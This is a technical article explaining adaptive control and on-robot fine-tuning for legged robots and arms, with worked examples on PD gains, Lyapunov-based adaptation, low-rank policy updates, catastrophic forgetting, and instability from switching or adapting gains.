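Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, was fussier. To compare gains fairly, Bronars and colleagues needed the same demonstrated motion at every setting. They recorded simulated demonstrations as torques, then calculated which target would make the PD loop produce each torque:

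target = position + (torque + Kd × velocity) / Kp

When the example joint is at rest, a torque of 10 newton-metres requires a target 0.1 radians ahead at a position gain of 100, and 0.025 radians ahead at a gain of 400. If the network's target is off by 0.01 radians, the torque is off by 1 newton-metre at the lower gain and by 4 at the higher. Soft gains therefore reduce the effect of the network's errors, and high damping slows the unwanted motion that remains. Soft, overdamped gains gave significantly higher success rates in all six simulated tasks, and they also did best on a real Franka arm. However, the networks trained with these gains fitted their training data less closely, so a builder who chose gains by lowest training loss would miss the ones that work best.

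Simulator fit was a similarly misleading guide to transfer to hardware. For each gain setting, the team fitted a simulator to the real arm's response to smooth, wave-like commands, trained a reaching policy in that simulator and ran it on the arm. Stiff, overdamped gains gave the best fit, with less than a tenth of the modelling error of the other settings, but they transferred worst because the arm shook at high frequency.

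The PD loop was stable under smooth commands, and the shaking appeared only when the policy was controlling the arm. Bronars and colleagues suspect that stiff gains turn small deviations into large torques, which push the arm into motion that the policy never encountered in training. Randomising the simulator's parameters by 10% didn't eliminate the shaking. Slowing the policy from 100 decisions a second to 10 reduced the share of runs with shaking from 21.8% to 5.0% across all gain settings. A slower policy suits an arm reaching for a point better than it suits a walking robot, which may not be able to wait a tenth of a second after a stumble.

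These experiments concern learning and transfer, and they don't show that a fixed loop adapts. Unless the policy infers changes from recent motion, another part of the controller has to adapt.

### Model-reference adaptive control, step by step

An adaptive layer can change how the robot executes the policy's targets while the policy stays frozen. Model-reference adaptive control does this by making the robot's response match that of a reference model. The MIT rule had the same aim but didn't guarantee stability. Later designs derive the update from a Lyapunov function, so in the idealised case the adaptation can't destabilise the loop.

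Suppose the example joint's damping of 20 comes half from friction and half from the controller (Kd = 10). If fresh lubricant halves the friction to 5, the total damping drops to 15 and the joint starts to overshoot slightly. Raising Kd to 15 would restore the old behaviour, but the controller has no information about the lubricant.

The designer first chooses a reference model, here the joint as it used to be:

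model acceleration = 100 × (target − model position) − 20 × model velocity

The controller simulates this model while the real joint moves, giving both the same target. It then subtracts the model's velocity from the joint's velocity to get an error e, and adjusts the damping gain:

rate of change of Kd = γ × joint velocity × e

The number γ sets how fast the damping gain adapts. If the joint is moving forwards faster than the model, both factors are positive and the gain rises. If the joint is moving forwards more slowly than the model, e is negative and the gain falls.

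To see why the gain can't run away, consider the quantity

V = ½ × e² + ½ × 100 × (joint position − model position)² + (Kd − 15)² / (2γ)

The first two terms of V measure how far the joint deviates from the model, and the last measures the error in the gain. Differentiating V and substituting the equations above leaves −20 × e², so V never rises. The update rule makes every term containing the unknown number 15 cancel, so the controller works without that number. For any bounded target, the velocity error decays to zero. The gain may never reach 15, because the update stops whenever the joint stops moving.

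Vernade and colleagues give the general rule for a digital controller that adjusts several gains at once:

next gains = gains − Γ × (signals that the gains multiply) × (BᵀPe)

Here e lists all the errors, P weights them, B describes how commands enter the robot's motion, and Γ is the step size. (The joint's rule has no minus sign because Kd already has one in the torque equation.) The proof requires the matching assumption that some set of gains would make the real robot behave exactly like the model. The lubricated joint satisfies it because raising Kd exactly replaces the lost friction. A digital controller must also take small enough steps, because sampling adds terms that the continuous calculation leaves out.

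### The Half-Cheetah demonstration

In August 2026, Vernade and colleagues put such a layer under the frozen policy for the Half-Cheetah, the simulated runner whose performance had dropped when they halved its joint damping. Because only the torques had become unsuitable, they trained a policy that outputs desired joint angles, and a simple controller at each joint turned these into torque commands:

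command = k₁ × desired angle + k₂ × angle + k₃ × velocity

With the three gains fixed at 1, −1 and 0, equivalent to a spring with no added damping, the runner did as well as the original torque policy, and only slightly better than it when the runner's existing damping was halved. The robot was still not robust, although choosing targets instead of torques had made the policy's outputs reusable.

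The researchers built a reference model by recording 200,000 steps of normal running and fitting a linear model to each joint. They had changed only the damping, so the adaptive layer adjusted only the velocity gain k₃, which was enough to restore the runner's performance.

Vernade and colleagues had to depart from the theory to get this to work. They used a step size of 10⁻⁷, because the linear model ignores the robot's nonlinear dynamics and larger steps risked instability. They also clamped the gain to between −0.3 and 0.3. The biggest departure was in how they computed the error. When feet strike the ground, the joints move in ways that no linear model can reproduce, so the model's state drifted far from the robot's and the error stopped being informative. They therefore reset the model to the robot's actual state at every step and used only the one-step prediction error. They acknowledge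 that this forfeits the theoretical guarantee.

The test was also favourable, because the researchers knew which property had changed and let only the relevant gain adapt. A builder who doesn't know what will change has to let more gains adapt, and each one gives the layer another way to fit the error incorrectly.

If a robot meets the assumptions of the theory, a proof can cover the policy and the adaptive layer together. Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *Integration of adaptive control and reinforcement learning for real-time control and learning*, train a policy on the reference model and use an adaptive inner loop to bring the real robot's behaviour closer to that model. They prove that the robot's motion stays bounded despite unknown parameters. The proof assumes that the controller can measure the full state and that the unknown effects enter through the same channels as the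 commands. If the motors have limits, the proof covers only robots that start inside a bounded region. The paper tests the method on a simulated quadrotor landing on a moving platform, which has none of the repeated foot impacts that spoiled the reference model for the runner.

### From the L1 add-on to APEX

In an early hardware example, *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies With L1 Adaptive Control* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) added a layer to already trained policies. The layer predicts the robot's motion from the nominal model, estimates the disturbance from the prediction error, smooths the estimate and subtracts it from the policy's command. With this layer, a real two-link pendulum with a motor at only one joint could swing up and balance despite a weakened motor and added weights. The pendulum failed only in the most extreme case, and even there it succeeded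 when the layer was added to a policy trained with domain randomisation.

In simulation, the layer kept a quadrotor close to its ideal path when its mass and inertia were two to five times their normal values. It was less successful in a sideways wind, because it can cancel only matched disturbances, which act through the same channels as the commands. A sideways wind is unmatched because the propellers push only along the quadrotor's own axis, so the quadrotor has to tilt before it can resist a sideways force.

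*APEX* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) addresses arms whose manufacturers don't let users change or even inspect the controller's gains. It adds a layer between the policy and the controller, and this layer changes the target that the controller receives. The policies tested had learned from demonstrations, but the layer doesn't depend on how a policy was trained.

A policy usually sends positions without velocities, so the PD loop treats every target as stationary and lags behind a moving one. If the example joint's target moves at 0.5 radians per second, the damping term holds the joint back by 20 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.1 radians. The layer would have to send a target that leads by the same amount. In general, leaving out disturbances,

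sent target = intended position + (Kd/Kp) × intended velocity + (J/Kp) × intended acceleration

APEX isn't given the values of J, Kp or Kd, so it adjusts its own coefficients from the tracking error, using the same Lyapunov approach as model-reference control.

Zhao and colleagues' stability theorem assumes a single joint with constant inertia and gains, a bounded disturbance and a fixed policy target. They conclude that everything stays bounded and that the error settles within a range proportional to the largest disturbance. An ordinary PD loop already does this when its target is fixed, so the theorem is about adaptation preserving this behavior and doesn't show that tracking improves. Even that conclusion is doubtful when there is a disturbance, because nothing in the proof pulls the estimated coefficients back if they drift.

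A working policy also changes its target many times a second. Zhao and colleagues apply the theorem separately to each interval between changes. This doesn't show that the robot will converge to a moving target. Their experiments used a simpler version of the layer than the one they analysed, and capped the correction to each command at 0.10.

In simulation, when the team replayed expert demonstrations through a badly tuned controller, APEX reduced the tracking error by 41.2% and raised the success rate from 62.5% to 81.3%. On simulated peg insertion, the success rate was about 66% without correction, 82.2% with the best of 64 fixed corrections and 89.3% with adaptation. A fixed correction therefore provided most of the benefit, although somebody would have had to find the right one first.

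The hardware results are much less impressive. On a UR5, a common industrial arm, two policies each ran three tasks, with 20 trials per task with APEX and 20 without. Success rates improved in four of the six policy-task combinations and got worse in two, and total successes rose from 55 to 59 out of 120. The arm tracked its targets more accurately in all three tasks, but that is of limited use if the policy sends the arm to the wrong place.

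### RoboAda and the question of whether anything changed

An adaptive layer can also do damage by reacting to noise on a robot that hasn't changed. *RoboAda* (November 2026) guards against this by including "nothing has changed" among its possible explanations. It works with large frozen policies that turn camera images and an instruction into a short sequence of planned movements. After each sequence, a network trained on the unchanged robot estimates which commands that robot would have needed to produce the motion that occurred. If the estimate is half the command sent, the robot is probably carrying out only half of each command.

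*RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fits three hypotheses to these estimates for each direction of movement. The first is that the robot is unchanged, the second is that it scales and shifts every command, and the third is that its response depends on its state, as when it picks up a heavy object. Before using new data to refit a hypothesis, the program checks how well that hypothesis predicted the data and weights it accordingly, so a flexible hypothesis can't gain weight just by fitting noise after the fact.

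The next command minimises the expected squared error across the weighted hypotheses. Suppose the planned movement is 1 unit, and the evidence is split evenly between an unchanged robot and one that carries out half of each command. Sending 2 would be right for the weak robot and a serious overshoot for the unchanged one. Ignoring uncertainty within each hypothesis, the formula gives

command = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 0.5²) = 1.2

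As evidence accumulates that the robot is weak, the command approaches 2. In the simulations, the estimated scale reached its true value within four to six sequences.

To see how much RoboAda could still improve, Zhang and colleagues compared it with an oracle, a version given the true scale, offset and delay. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Change to the commands | Frozen policy | RoboAda | Oracle |
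|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offsets from an existing benchmark | 74.5 | 91.0 | 96.8 |
| The team's own scaling and offset changes | 29.2 | 77.9 | 82.9 |

RoboAda closed 74% of the gap to the oracle in the first row and 91% in the second. These changes suit it best because its second hypothesis describes them exactly. Across a broader set of eleven physical changes, including delays, loads and weak joints, it raised the average success rate of five policies from 27.8% to 62.9%.

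The "unchanged" hypothesis mattered. Under random noise, one of the frozen policies succeeded in 58.9% of trials. Always assuming a scaled and shifted robot reduced this to 50.9%, and always assuming a state-dependent response reduced it to 31.2%. With all three hypotheses, success was 62.8%. With no changes to the robot or its conditions, RoboAda stayed within four percentage points of the frozen policies.

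All of these results come from simulation, and RoboAda has no proof of closed-loop stability. Because little of APEX's improvement carried over to the UR5, it is unclear how much RoboAda would help on a real robot.

### Changes that need a new behaviour

An adaptive layer can cancel a change if the original plan is still right, the commands can counteract the change's effect, and the motors have strength to spare. These conditions usually hold for extra joint friction, a mistuned controller, a constant offset, and a moderate payload on an arm with a motor at every joint.

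Correcting the motor commands may not be enough when the payload is heavier. The motor has to supply 40 newton-metres to accelerate the loaded example joint at 10 radians per second squared. If it can supply only 30, no correction will produce the planned motion, and the policy has to plan a slower one. RoboAda's results show this kind of limit. When objects in the simulator were 100 times heavier than normal, RoboAda raised one policy's success rate from 58.0% to 76.5%, but at 200 times the rate rose only from 36.8% to 45.0%.

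Slippery floors are another case. If a robot's gait needs more sideways force than the floor's friction can supply, tracking that gait more accurately won't stop the robot from slipping. It needs shorter steps or a different posture. Similarly, a drone in a sideways wind has to lean into it, and a robot placing a book that no longer fits its gap has to change its approach or use another gap.

The same applies to changes to the task itself. Zhang and colleagues combined physical faults with changes that occurred while the robot was working. When the lighting changed, RoboAda raised one policy's success rate from 19.4% to 55.6%. When the target object moved, the success rate rose only from 2.5% to 10.0%, because the layer executes the plan it receives and can't replace it.

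A builder can often tell these cases apart by comparing planned and actual motion in failed runs. If the robot strayed from its planned motion while its motors were below their limits, an adaptive layer may help. If it followed the plan and failed anyway, the policy has to learn something new.

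## Continuing to train on the physical robot

According to *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), a policy that takes recent motion as input only selects the best match from the dynamics used in training. If the robot needs a strategy that the original training never covered, fine-tuning on the robot can produce one by changing the policy's weights.

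Training on the physical robot normally starts with a policy that has learned in simulation to keep the robot upright, since a policy that falls every second produces data mostly about falling. The builder then chooses which weights to train. Training all of them allows the largest change, but a few minutes of motion contain little information for setting hundreds of thousands of weights. The alternative is to freeze the policy and train a small addition that has no effect at first, so the robot begins with the behaviour it learned in simulation.

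Next, the robot runs the policy with small random variations and records what happens. After each batch of data, the learning algorithm updates the permitted weights, and the updated policy collects the next batch. In *H-Zero*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) recommend starting with small variations because large ones destabilise walking, although they did their own fine-tuning in simulation.

Finally, the builder compares the old and new policies with the random variations switched off, and restores the old weights if the new ones are no better. It is best to alternate between the two policies during this test, because motors warm up over a training session and a warm robot may perform differently with either policy.

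### Rank-1 updates on a four-legged robot

Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, fine-tuned trotting and jumping policies for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They froze the simulated policy and added a low-rank update to every layer, a technique that engineers developed for large language models. If W is a layer's weight matrix, with a row for each output and a column for each input, the layer uses

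new weights = W + B × A

up to a constant scaling factor. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so one number from each determines every entry of the update. A layer with 256 inputs and 128 outputs has 32,768 weights, but its rank-1 update has only 256 + 128 = 384 numbers to learn. Over the whole network, this removed about 99% of the trainable parameters. B starts at zero, so the update does too.

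Two copies of the example joint show what such an update can and can't do. Each has a position gain of 100, so the controller is a 2 × 2 matrix that turns two position errors into two torques. If both joints pick up the load, both position gains should rise by 300. That takes two independent changes, which is a rank-2 update. A rank-1 update could instead add 150 times the sum of the two errors to both torques. This is exactly right when both joints lag by the same amount, and does nothing when their errors are equal and opposite. A gait repeats the same few patterns of error over and over, which may be why rank 1 can be enough for it. (A deep network also gets one such update per layer, so its overall change can be more complicated than in this example.)

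The critic also needed updates. When Daneshmand and colleagues adapted only the actor, training failed to converge because the frozen critic kept predicting the rewards that actions would have earned in the original simulator.

For safety, a filter checks the robot's tilt at every step. If the tilt passes a limit, a separate recovery policy takes over and brings the robot back to a stable stance. The researchers trained this policy in simulation with wide domain randomisation and use it for both tasks. They set the tilt limits by hand because limits learned in simulation didn't match the real robot.

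The experiments compared SLowRL with full fine-tuning, in which PPO updates every weight, with and without the filter and recovery policy. The starting policy was deliberately fragile. The table gives the number of failures, such as falls, per training run, averaged over four runs.

| Method | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no recovery policy | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| Full fine-tuning with recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
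| SLowRL | 0 | 2.0 |

For jumping, the recovery policy prevented most of the failures, and the low-rank update prevented most of the rest. The counts are less certain than the ranking, because the paper's text gives 27 failures where the table gives 17.5, and the text reports no failures for SLowRL. The trotting counts must come from simulation, since the hardware experiments covered only the jump.

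SLowRL also took an average of 46.5% less time than full fine-tuning to regain the policy's original performance (38% less for trotting and 55% less for jumping). Both figures come from moving the policy from one simulator to another. Daneshmand and colleagues also compared ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8. Rank 1 regained the original performance first, after 75 minutes, and the higher ranks still hadn't overtaken it after 230 minutes. But all other settings stayed the same, so the higher ranks might have done better with their own tuning.

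On the real Go2, an hour of training a rank-1 update raised the average reward for jumping from −19 to −7, while full fine-tuning with the recovery policy levelled off near −15. This is good evidence that such an update can improve a dynamic skill on hardware. How much better the jumps became is less clear, because the only other hardware result is a 9% improvement in how consistently the feet followed the planned contact pattern.

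### A robot arm as the trainer

A humanoid is more likely than a four-legged robot to fall while exploring. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) hung ToddlerBot, a humanoid 56 cm tall and weighing 3.4 kg, from an industrial arm by four elastic ropes. The humanoid walked on a treadmill while the arm followed its horizontal movements, measured the force on the ropes and lifted it back into position after a failure.

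As in the first phase of RMA, the policy learned in simulation to act on a vector z that summarises the robot's physical properties, here in 1,024 numbers. Hu and colleagues then searched for one value of z that worked reasonably well across all 1,000 simulated versions of the robot, whereas RMA estimates z from recent motion. On the real robot, they froze the policy and used PPO to adjust only z, starting from that value. They trained a new critic from scratch because the one trained in simulation relied on measurements that the real robot couldn't supply.

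The reward was

exp(−100 × (speed − target speed)²)

so an error of 0.05 metres per second earned 0.78 and an error of 0.1 earned 0.37. A robot on a treadmill stays in roughly the same place, so the researchers used the belt's speed as its walking speed. A controller set the belt speed from the pull on the ropes and the lean of the torso. In principle, then, a policy could earn reward by pulling on the ropes without walking any better, which makes a separate test at a fixed belt speed important.

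After 20 minutes of training, the robot walked twice as fast as before. In the fixed-speed test, at 0.15 metres per second, the average vertical force on the ropes was 0.95 newtons, down from 3.65 before tuning. The robot weighs about 33 newtons, so the share of its weight supported by the arm fell from about 11% to 3%. Its torso was only slightly steadier. Hu and colleagues ran each method three times. Tuning the weights of an ordinary policy directly worked at first, but performance then collapsed. Training a correction on top of a frozen policy left a vertical force of 2.32 newtons.

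The amount of support from the arm also affected training. In the successful runs, the arm came down by 2 cm over 50,000 steps, gradually withdrawing its support. When the arm stayed high throughout, the reward rose quickly during training but dropped sharply in the test, where the arm was lower. When the arm started low, the robot fell often and learned slowly.

In a second task, ToddlerBot took less than 15 minutes to learn from scratch how to swing on its ropes, with all its policy's weights free to change. It learned fastest when the arm helped the swing part of the time, but even an arm that sometimes damped the swing gave better results than one that didn't move.

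Hu and colleagues also tried RMA on this robot, without any training on the hardware. The robot leaned forward, and the arm often had to catch it. They had shortened RMA's history from 50 steps to 15, so this wasn't RMA at its best, but the result suggests that 20 minutes of training on the real robot can correct errors that remain when a controller only infers from motion.

### Learning a model of the altered robot

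*HumanoidNDM* (2026) presents a method meant to get more from each second of robot time than PPO does. The method learns a model of how the altered robot moves, then improves the policy by training it in that model. The researchers tested it on a Unitree G1 humanoid that had learned to copy recorded human movements.

Each cycle starts with the robot performing the movement once. To explore, the program slightly varies the reference movement, with variations slower than 1 hertz, and the policy follows the altered version. On the real robot, this caused about a thirteenth as much joint jitter as adding random noise to the commands, and only slightly more than not exploring. The program also adjusts the size of the variations so that the data cover the situations near the policy's current behaviour.

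A neural network then learns to predict the robot's next state from its last ten states and actions. To update the policy, the program starts from a recorded moment and uses the network to predict how the robot would move under the policy for 128 steps, or about 2.6 seconds. It adds up the tracking error, works backwards through the predictions to find how each of the policy's weights affected it, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. M-GAPS uses a model's slopes similarly, but it tunes only a few gains, and an engineer supplies the model. A neural network has a slope everywhere, even at the instant a foot lands, but the slope there may be inaccurate.

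Each cycle takes about 13 seconds. The movement and the return to the starting pose take ten, and computation takes three. The team ran 200 cycles for each of five movements (about 43 minutes per movement) and 50 for the sixth, capping a pen. They repeated every experiment three times. The table shows the results for the three movements with added weights.

| Movement and load | Before tuning | Trained in simulation with the load | Tuned on the robot |
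|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing on one leg, 1.5 kg on each calf: time the foot stayed up | 0 s | 0.40 s | 1.90 s |
| Swinging the arms, 1.5 kg on one hand: height that hand reached | 0.98 m | 1.43 m | 1.40 m |
| Capping a pen, 0.75 kg on one hand: remaining gap | 3.5 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |

For two of these movements, a builder who knew the load could have simulated it and done just as well. On-robot training is more useful when the change is difficult to simulate. Tuning also helped when the robot had elastic bands on its wrists, carried a bucket of sloshing water or had damaged motors. The team didn't compare the method with other fine-tuning methods on hardware. In simulation, across 15 combinations of movement and disturbance, the method reduced the position error of the robot's body parts by 30%, compared with 23% and 9% for two earlier methods given the same amount of data.

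HumanoidNDM updates the whole policy instead of freezing it and training a small addition, and none of its hardware runs failed. Tuning a whole policy can therefore work, and the collapse that Hu and colleagues saw may have more to do with how noisy PPO's updates are when data are scarce.

Dai and colleagues collected about 30 minutes of data from their two-legged robot, fitted a model to the data, and then retrained the policy entirely in that model. The retrained policies succeeded in four of five trials with the 15 kg load and in all five on oiled plastic, where the original policy had always failed.

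With this approach, the policy can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. In one simulated example, a model fitted to data from a single policy predicted steady walking under another policy, but the simulated robot collapsed immediately. Dai and colleagues therefore collected data with 20 versions of the policy, including unfinished ones from earlier in training. They also penalised the policy for entering states where several predictions of the next state disagreed. In simulation, removing that penalty reduced success on a slippery floor from 93.6% to 77.6%. Extending the model's predictions from two seconds to 20 reduced it to 12.6%, because small errors accumulated. HumanoidNDM is partly protected because each updated policy runs on the robot within seconds, so bad predictions show up in the next recording.

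### Falls, wear and missing rewards

Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026), in *SHOES*, fine-tuned a Go2 wearing human shoes without a recovery policy or a supporting arm. To keep the robot within a 3 by 2 metre area, their program commanded it to walk towards random points inside the area. The robot stayed inside, and no training run needed an emergency stop. But a person would have had to pick it up after every fall, and Tsuruhara and colleagues say the method isn't practical yet for shoes that cause frequent falls.

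Training also heats and wears the robot, so the robot changes while the controller is being tuned to it. In the HumanoidNDM experiments, motors sometimes overheated, and the team resumed from the last saved version. Slower changes are harder to notice. The HumanoidNDM dynamics model learns from the last 100 recordings, which span about 22 minutes, so if a joint loosens during that time, the model learns an average of the tight joint and the loose one. The method assumes that the disturbance stays constant. PPO discards old data after each update, which reduces this problem but slows training. None of these studies measured how much the robot had changed by the end of a session.

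A reward that takes one line of code in a simulator can require laboratory equipment on a physical robot. Daneshmand and colleagues used a motion-capture system to measure the robot's position and speed. Hu and colleagues needed the treadmill and force sensor, and still couldn't measure the forces under the feet. Tsuruhara and colleagues needed only a tracking camera and a motion sensor, because they rewarded only speed and turning. HumanoidNDM needs only the robot's built-in sensors, because its goal is to match a recorded pose. But the pose error doesn't include the robot's position in the room, so a robot could copy every limb movement and still drift off course.

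Anyone who wants to fine-tune a robot in a warehouse or on a building site should therefore start with the reward, because the robot can learn there only if it can measure success with the sensors it carries.

### Forgetting the original gait

Fine-tuning improves whatever the new data and reward measure. It also changes weights that produce the robot's other behaviour, and nothing in the update preserves that behaviour. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting.

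Gu's doctoral dissertation, *Toward Robust, Contact-Aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026), describes a policy for the humanoid Digit that first learned to imitate a conventional walking controller. Reinforcement learning then tuned the policy for speed and rough ground. The tuned policy swung the robot's feet inwards and used a narrower stance. These changes improved sideways speed control in the training simulator, but made the robot more likely to kick its own leg or trip in another simulator or on hardware.

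Gu's remedy adds a penalty for departing from the conventional controller's actions, which matters most where that controller is reliable. The conventional controller assumes that the body's centre of mass stays at a constant height, so the penalty's weight depends on the vertical speed of the centre of mass:

weight = 5 × exp(−(vertical speed)² / 0.0159)

On flat ground, the vertical speed is near zero and the weight is close to 5. The weight falls to 2.7 at 0.1 metres per second and to about 0.1 at 0.25 metres per second, which leaves the policy almost unconstrained in how it climbs a slope.

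On the real Digit, the conventional controller reached 0.5 metres per second. A policy with a constant penalty reached 1.1, and one with the variable penalty reached 1.5. On a board coated with poppy seeds or oil, the policy with the variable penalty stayed upright in all five trials. The policy tuned without a penalty succeeded in 40% of trials, and the one with the constant penalty failed every trial.

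These results support the remedy for tuning in simulation, where Gu did all the training. The training used about 400 million samples, which a single robot collecting 50 a second would need three months to gather. On a physical robot, a frozen copy of the policy trained in simulation could replace the conventional controller as the behaviour to preserve. The builder would then need a signal that shows when the old behaviour no longer applies. Vertical speed would not work for every change because, as Gu points out, a foot can slip without affecting it.

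Tsuruhara and colleagues avoid overwriting the old gait by training a separate module for each pair of shoes. The policy from simulation has about 190,000 weights, which stay frozen. The module has around 5,600 trainable parameters, which scale and shift the policy's internal signals within fixed limits and adjust its final actions. When the shoes come off, removing the module restores the original policy exactly.

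In simulation, shoes reduced the robot's speed in the commanded direction to 67% of its barefoot value, and 30,000 steps of training restored it to 93.5%, averaged over six runs. Those steps take about ten minutes on the real robot. In the only speed test on hardware, the Go2 was commanded to walk backwards at 0.3 metres per second. It reached 0.10 in shoes before training and 0.25 afterwards. It had reached only 0.15 barefoot, so the training also corrected some of the original reality gap.

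A low-rank update can be removed in the same way. But freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee that the robot keeps its old skills while the update is active, because the robot acts on the combined output. A person or another program also has to select the right module. That is easy when someone changes the robot's shoes, but a gearbox wears out gradually, so there is no obvious moment to switch.

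### Freezing the result or learning indefinitely

A builder can fine-tune for a fixed period, test the result and freeze it, or let the robot keep learning for as long as it is in use. The hardware evidence covers only the first option. Training lasted ten minutes in SHOES, 20 minutes for ToddlerBot's walking, and an hour or less for the Go2's jump and the G1's movements. Dai and colleagues used a single batch of data. *HumanoidNDM* calls its method online because the policy changes between movements, but training ended after a set number of cycles and the disturbance stayed the same throughout.

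Daneshmand and colleagues look forward to robots that adapt continuously without engineers. Their work makes individual sessions safer, but an hour of jumping is little evidence of what months of updates would do. A robot that worked on dry concrete all summer could gradually lose its ability to walk on ice, and nobody would notice until winter. Continuous learning would also require a way to supervise the robot in service and a reward the robot could always measure. M-GAPS updates continuously, but it changes only a few gains, and its experiments were also short.

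For now, it makes more sense to fine-tune in separate sessions. The robot works with fixed weights, and when its performance drops permanently, the builder runs another session, tests old and new skills, and keeps the previous version in case the new one performs worse. This suits a permanently heavier tool or a worn joint, but not a load that changes every few minutes, because the load would change again before training finished. A policy that takes recent motion as input, or a controller that retunes its gains, is more likely to adapt in time.

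## How adaptation can make a stable loop unstable

A controller that changes while the robot moves can be unstable even if every setting it uses is stable when held fixed, because its behaviour depends on the timing of the changes as well as on the settings. This makes it harder to test than a fixed controller, which an engineer can test before the robot uses it.

### Switching between two stable settings

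Consider a robot hand with a mass of 1 kg, a damping of 2 N·s/m and a stiffness k that a learner can set to either 400 or 100 N/m. If x is its distance from the target, then

acceleration + 2 × velocity + k × x = 0

Both stiffness settings, 400 and 100, are stable. After a nudge, the hand swings back and forth, and each half-swing is 15% smaller than the last at 400 and 27% smaller at 100.

Now suppose the learner uses 400 whenever the hand moves towards the target and 100 whenever it moves away. The hand starts at rest, 10 cm off target. The stiff spring pulls it in, and it passes the target after 0.08 seconds at 1.84 metres per second. The soft spring then takes 0.15 seconds to stop it, 15.9 cm past the target. Every half-swing multiplies the amplitude by about 1.6, so in ten half-swings, or 2.3 seconds, a 1 cm disturbance grows to about a metre.

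The hand's energy explains the growth. For a mass of 1 kg, the energy is ½ × velocity² + ½ × k × x². If k can change, differentiating this sum gives

velocity × acceleration + k × x × velocity + ½ × (rate of change of k) × x²

Substituting the equation of motion turns the first two terms into −2 × velocity², the energy lost to damping. The last term is the energy that the change in stiffness adds. It is positive when the stiffness rises and largest when the hand is far from the target.

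At 10 cm and a stiffness of 100, the spring stores 0.5 joules. Switching to 400 raises this to 2 joules before the hand moves. Damping removes about 0.7 joules during the half-swing. The switch back to 100 removes no energy because it happens at the target, where x is zero. The hand therefore ends the half-swing with about 1.3 joules, more than two and a half times the initial 0.5.

The opposite timing, stiff as the hand swings out and soft as it swings back, reduces the amplitude to 39% of its previous value each half-swing. A learner could reasonably learn this timing to calm the hand. But if its decisions took effect about a tenth of a second late, the stiffness would rise near the end of each outward swing, where stiffening adds the most energy, and the same rule would add to the swing instead of reducing it.

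A shared Lyapunov function, like the one for the certified quadrotor gain library, rules this out. Its formula doesn't contain k, so no switch can raise it. With the damping at 2, no such function exists for this hand, since the growing swings would contradict it. With the damping at 20,

V = ½ × (velocity + 10x)² + 125x²

falls at either stiffness, and the learner may switch whenever it likes. For this pair of settings, a quadratic function of this kind exists once the damping exceeds 10.

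A minimum holding time can work without a shared function. For the original hand, consider

W = ½ × (velocity + x)² + ½ × (k − 1) × x²

While k stays fixed, W falls at a rate of exactly 2W per second. Raising k from 100 to 400 multiplies W by at most 399/99, or about 4, and lowering k never increases it. W therefore has to fall by a factor of about 4 between one rise in stiffness and the next, which takes 0.7 seconds. Holding each of the two settings for at least 0.35 seconds is enough. In the unstable pattern, the learner held the settings for 0.08 and 0.15 seconds.

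The required holding time depends on the dynamics, which may change. If the hand picks up a load that brings the total mass to 4 kg, its swings die away a quarter as fast, and the required time rises to about 1.4 seconds. A holding time calculated for the empty hand would no longer guarantee stability.

In their PID study, Lawrence and colleagues plot the boundary between stable and unstable gains, and note that it applies to fixed gains. Staying on the stable side therefore doesn't prove that a controller is stable if it keeps changing its gains.

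### Dynamics that the model leaves out

A learner can also push a single gain too high, because its model of the robot includes nothing that makes a high gain unstable. Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein published the best-known example in the 1980s. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) analyse it and simulate a remedy in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*.

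The designer believes that the machine, which control engineers call the plant, is 2/(s + 1). In this notation s stands for differentiation with respect to time, so the output x obeys

rate of change of x = −x + 2 × command

The controller issues the command 1.5r − θx, where r is the desired output and θ is the gain it adapts. Substituting this gives

rate of change of x = −(1 + 2θ) × x + 3r

The reference model has −3x in place of the first term, so the correct gain is θ = 1. A higher gain makes the output settle faster, but at 3r/(1 + 2θ), which falls short of the desired value. A designer who trusts this model of the loop will conclude that no positive gain can make it unstable.

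The adaptation rule is

rate of change of θ = γ × x × e

where e is the output minus the reference model's output and γ sets the speed. As in other model-reference adaptive control, a Lyapunov function backs the rule. The quantity ½e² + (θ − 1)²/γ changes at a rate of −3e², so on the assumed plant it never rises.

The real plant has an extra factor, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), between the command and the machine. In a robot, this could be a motor that responds with a slight lag. For slow commands the factor is nearly 1, and its transients die out within about a third of a second, so a test with slow movements would hardly reveal it.

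With the extra factor, the loop's behaviour depends on the roots of

(s + 1)(s² + 30s + 229) + 458θ = s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458θ

At the edge of instability, the loop oscillates steadily at some frequency ω, which means that s² = −ω². The terms with odd powers, s³ + 259s, must then cancel, so ω² = 259 and ω is 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 swings per second. The other terms must cancel too:

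−31 × 259 + 229 + 458θ = 0

This gives θ = 7800/458, or about 17.03. At the critical frequency, the assumed plant lags the command by 86 degrees and the neglected factor adds another 94, for a total of half a cycle, so the feedback pushes the output in the wrong direction. Above a gain of 17.03, it pushes hard enough for the oscillation to grow.

Adaptation can push the gain past its limit of 17, even though the correct gain is 1. Hussain and colleagues gave the controller a command of 0.3 + 1.85 × sin(16.1t), which contains the critical frequency. At that frequency, the real output moves exactly opposite to the command while the reference model lags by only 79 degrees, so no value of θ can make the two outputs match. The oscillating part of x × e is positive when averaged over a cycle, so the rule keeps raising the gain. The constant part of the command pulls the gain back down once it exceeds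 1, but too weakly to stop the climb.

In the simulation, the gain took about 23 minutes (1,377.5 seconds) to reach the upper bound the researchers had set. When they removed the bound, the loop became unstable. The loop would still have been stable at the end of a ten-minute test. With a similar command at 8 radians per second, the error stayed below 1 and the gain never reached the bound.

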